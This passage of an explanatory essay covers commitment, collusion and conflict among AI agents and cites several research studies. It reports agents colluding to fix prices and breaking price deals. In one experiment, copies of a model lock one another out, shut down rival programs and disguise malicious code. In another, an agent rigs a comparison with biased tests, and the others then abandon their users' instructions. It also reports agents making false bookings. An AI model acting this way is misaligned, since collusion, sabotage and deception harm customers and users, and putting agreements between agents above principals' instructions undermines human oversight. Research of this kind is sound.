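Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choice between daring and swerving is unchanged, and daring is still better only when the other player dares less than one time in six. The players don't have to agree on who would have won, and their average payoff in the symmetric equilibrium rises from 2.67 to 3.83. Some real danger has to remain, so when both play the "dare" token, they draw lots and crash in five cases out of twelve.

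Making only the crash less harmful would leave the players worse off. If a crash lost each player 2 instead of 9 and nothing else changed, daring would be better whenever *p* was below 40 per cent. The players would crash 16 per cent of the time and average 2.2, less than in the original game. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, identifies a related obstacle in its April 2026 research agenda. An agent might demand more because it expects an agreement to make conflict less damaging, so others will join only if they can tell that it hasn't raised its demands. Agents might also insist on different safe improvements, or make crude commitments early on that rule out all of them.

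The agenda also raises the more speculative idea that an agent could make its commitments depend on why the other agent committed. For example, B could refuse any demand that A had committed to just to move first, so A would gain nothing by hurrying. But B would need to know A's reasons, which are harder to verify than what A will do. Even ordinary conditional commitments can require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says may be impractical.

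Some commitments need less openness. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises where others can detect a breach by watching the game, such as a promise never to use a certain weapon. The penalty for breaking such a promise must still be large enough to matter after the weapon has been used.

### Kept promises that harm others

Collusion is cooperation at the expense of somebody outside the agreement, usually in secret. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, and their payoffs match those of the pallet swap, with a high price corresponding to shipping. The devices that support honest trade can then also support a cartel. But the sellers' gain comes from their customers, who pay 2 more in total for the same goods when both prices are high. Customers are therefore better off if an agent is unreliable and undercuts its partner after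 promising to keep its price high.

Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations. The results suggest collusion, but high prices alone don't prove it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that sellers form a cartel only if they respond to undercutting with price cuts that make the undercutting unprofitable. Agents may also charge high prices because they misread the market, which calls for a different remedy.

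Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which three to eight profit-maximising agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence because they don't show what would have happened to an agent that undercut the rest.

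Such agreements don't always hold. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which three models ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Agents that differ can still collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger model set the price and a smaller one followed. Explicit instructions not to collude lowered prices, so such instructions can help if the principal wants competition.

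### Agents that fight, make peace and give way

Anthropic also found that its Claude models often cooperated badly when cooperation would have helped them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with repeated requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

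Shared goals were not always enough for agents to work together well. When up to 80 agents built a computer game together, the older models often abandoned their changes because of conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Newer models were also better at spotting liars. As one of four sources lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

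One experiment gave three copies of a model conflicting orders. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. In 98 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable models were not always gentler, as the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. Many of the successful truces included apologies, the removal of malicious code and a request for a human to decide.

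In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest over which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It won, and the others kept their agreement by handing the program over to it, which meant abandoning their users' instructions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also showed that agents can cooperate against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

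Strict obedience to principals would not solve the whole problem. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine reservation agents that make false bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty. The agents' combined actions leave almost everyone worse off, even though each agent serves its principal.

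An agent may owe something to its partner, its principal and people who never took part in the deal, and it can't always satisfy them all. If its principal can cancel any promise, partners have less reason to believe the agent. If nobody can cancel its commitments, the agent may carry out a mistaken promise or a threat even when everyone wants to stop it. If it keeps every agreement with other sellers, including agreements to fix prices, its customers may pay more. Anyone trying to make agents reliable must therefore decide whom they should be reliable toward.
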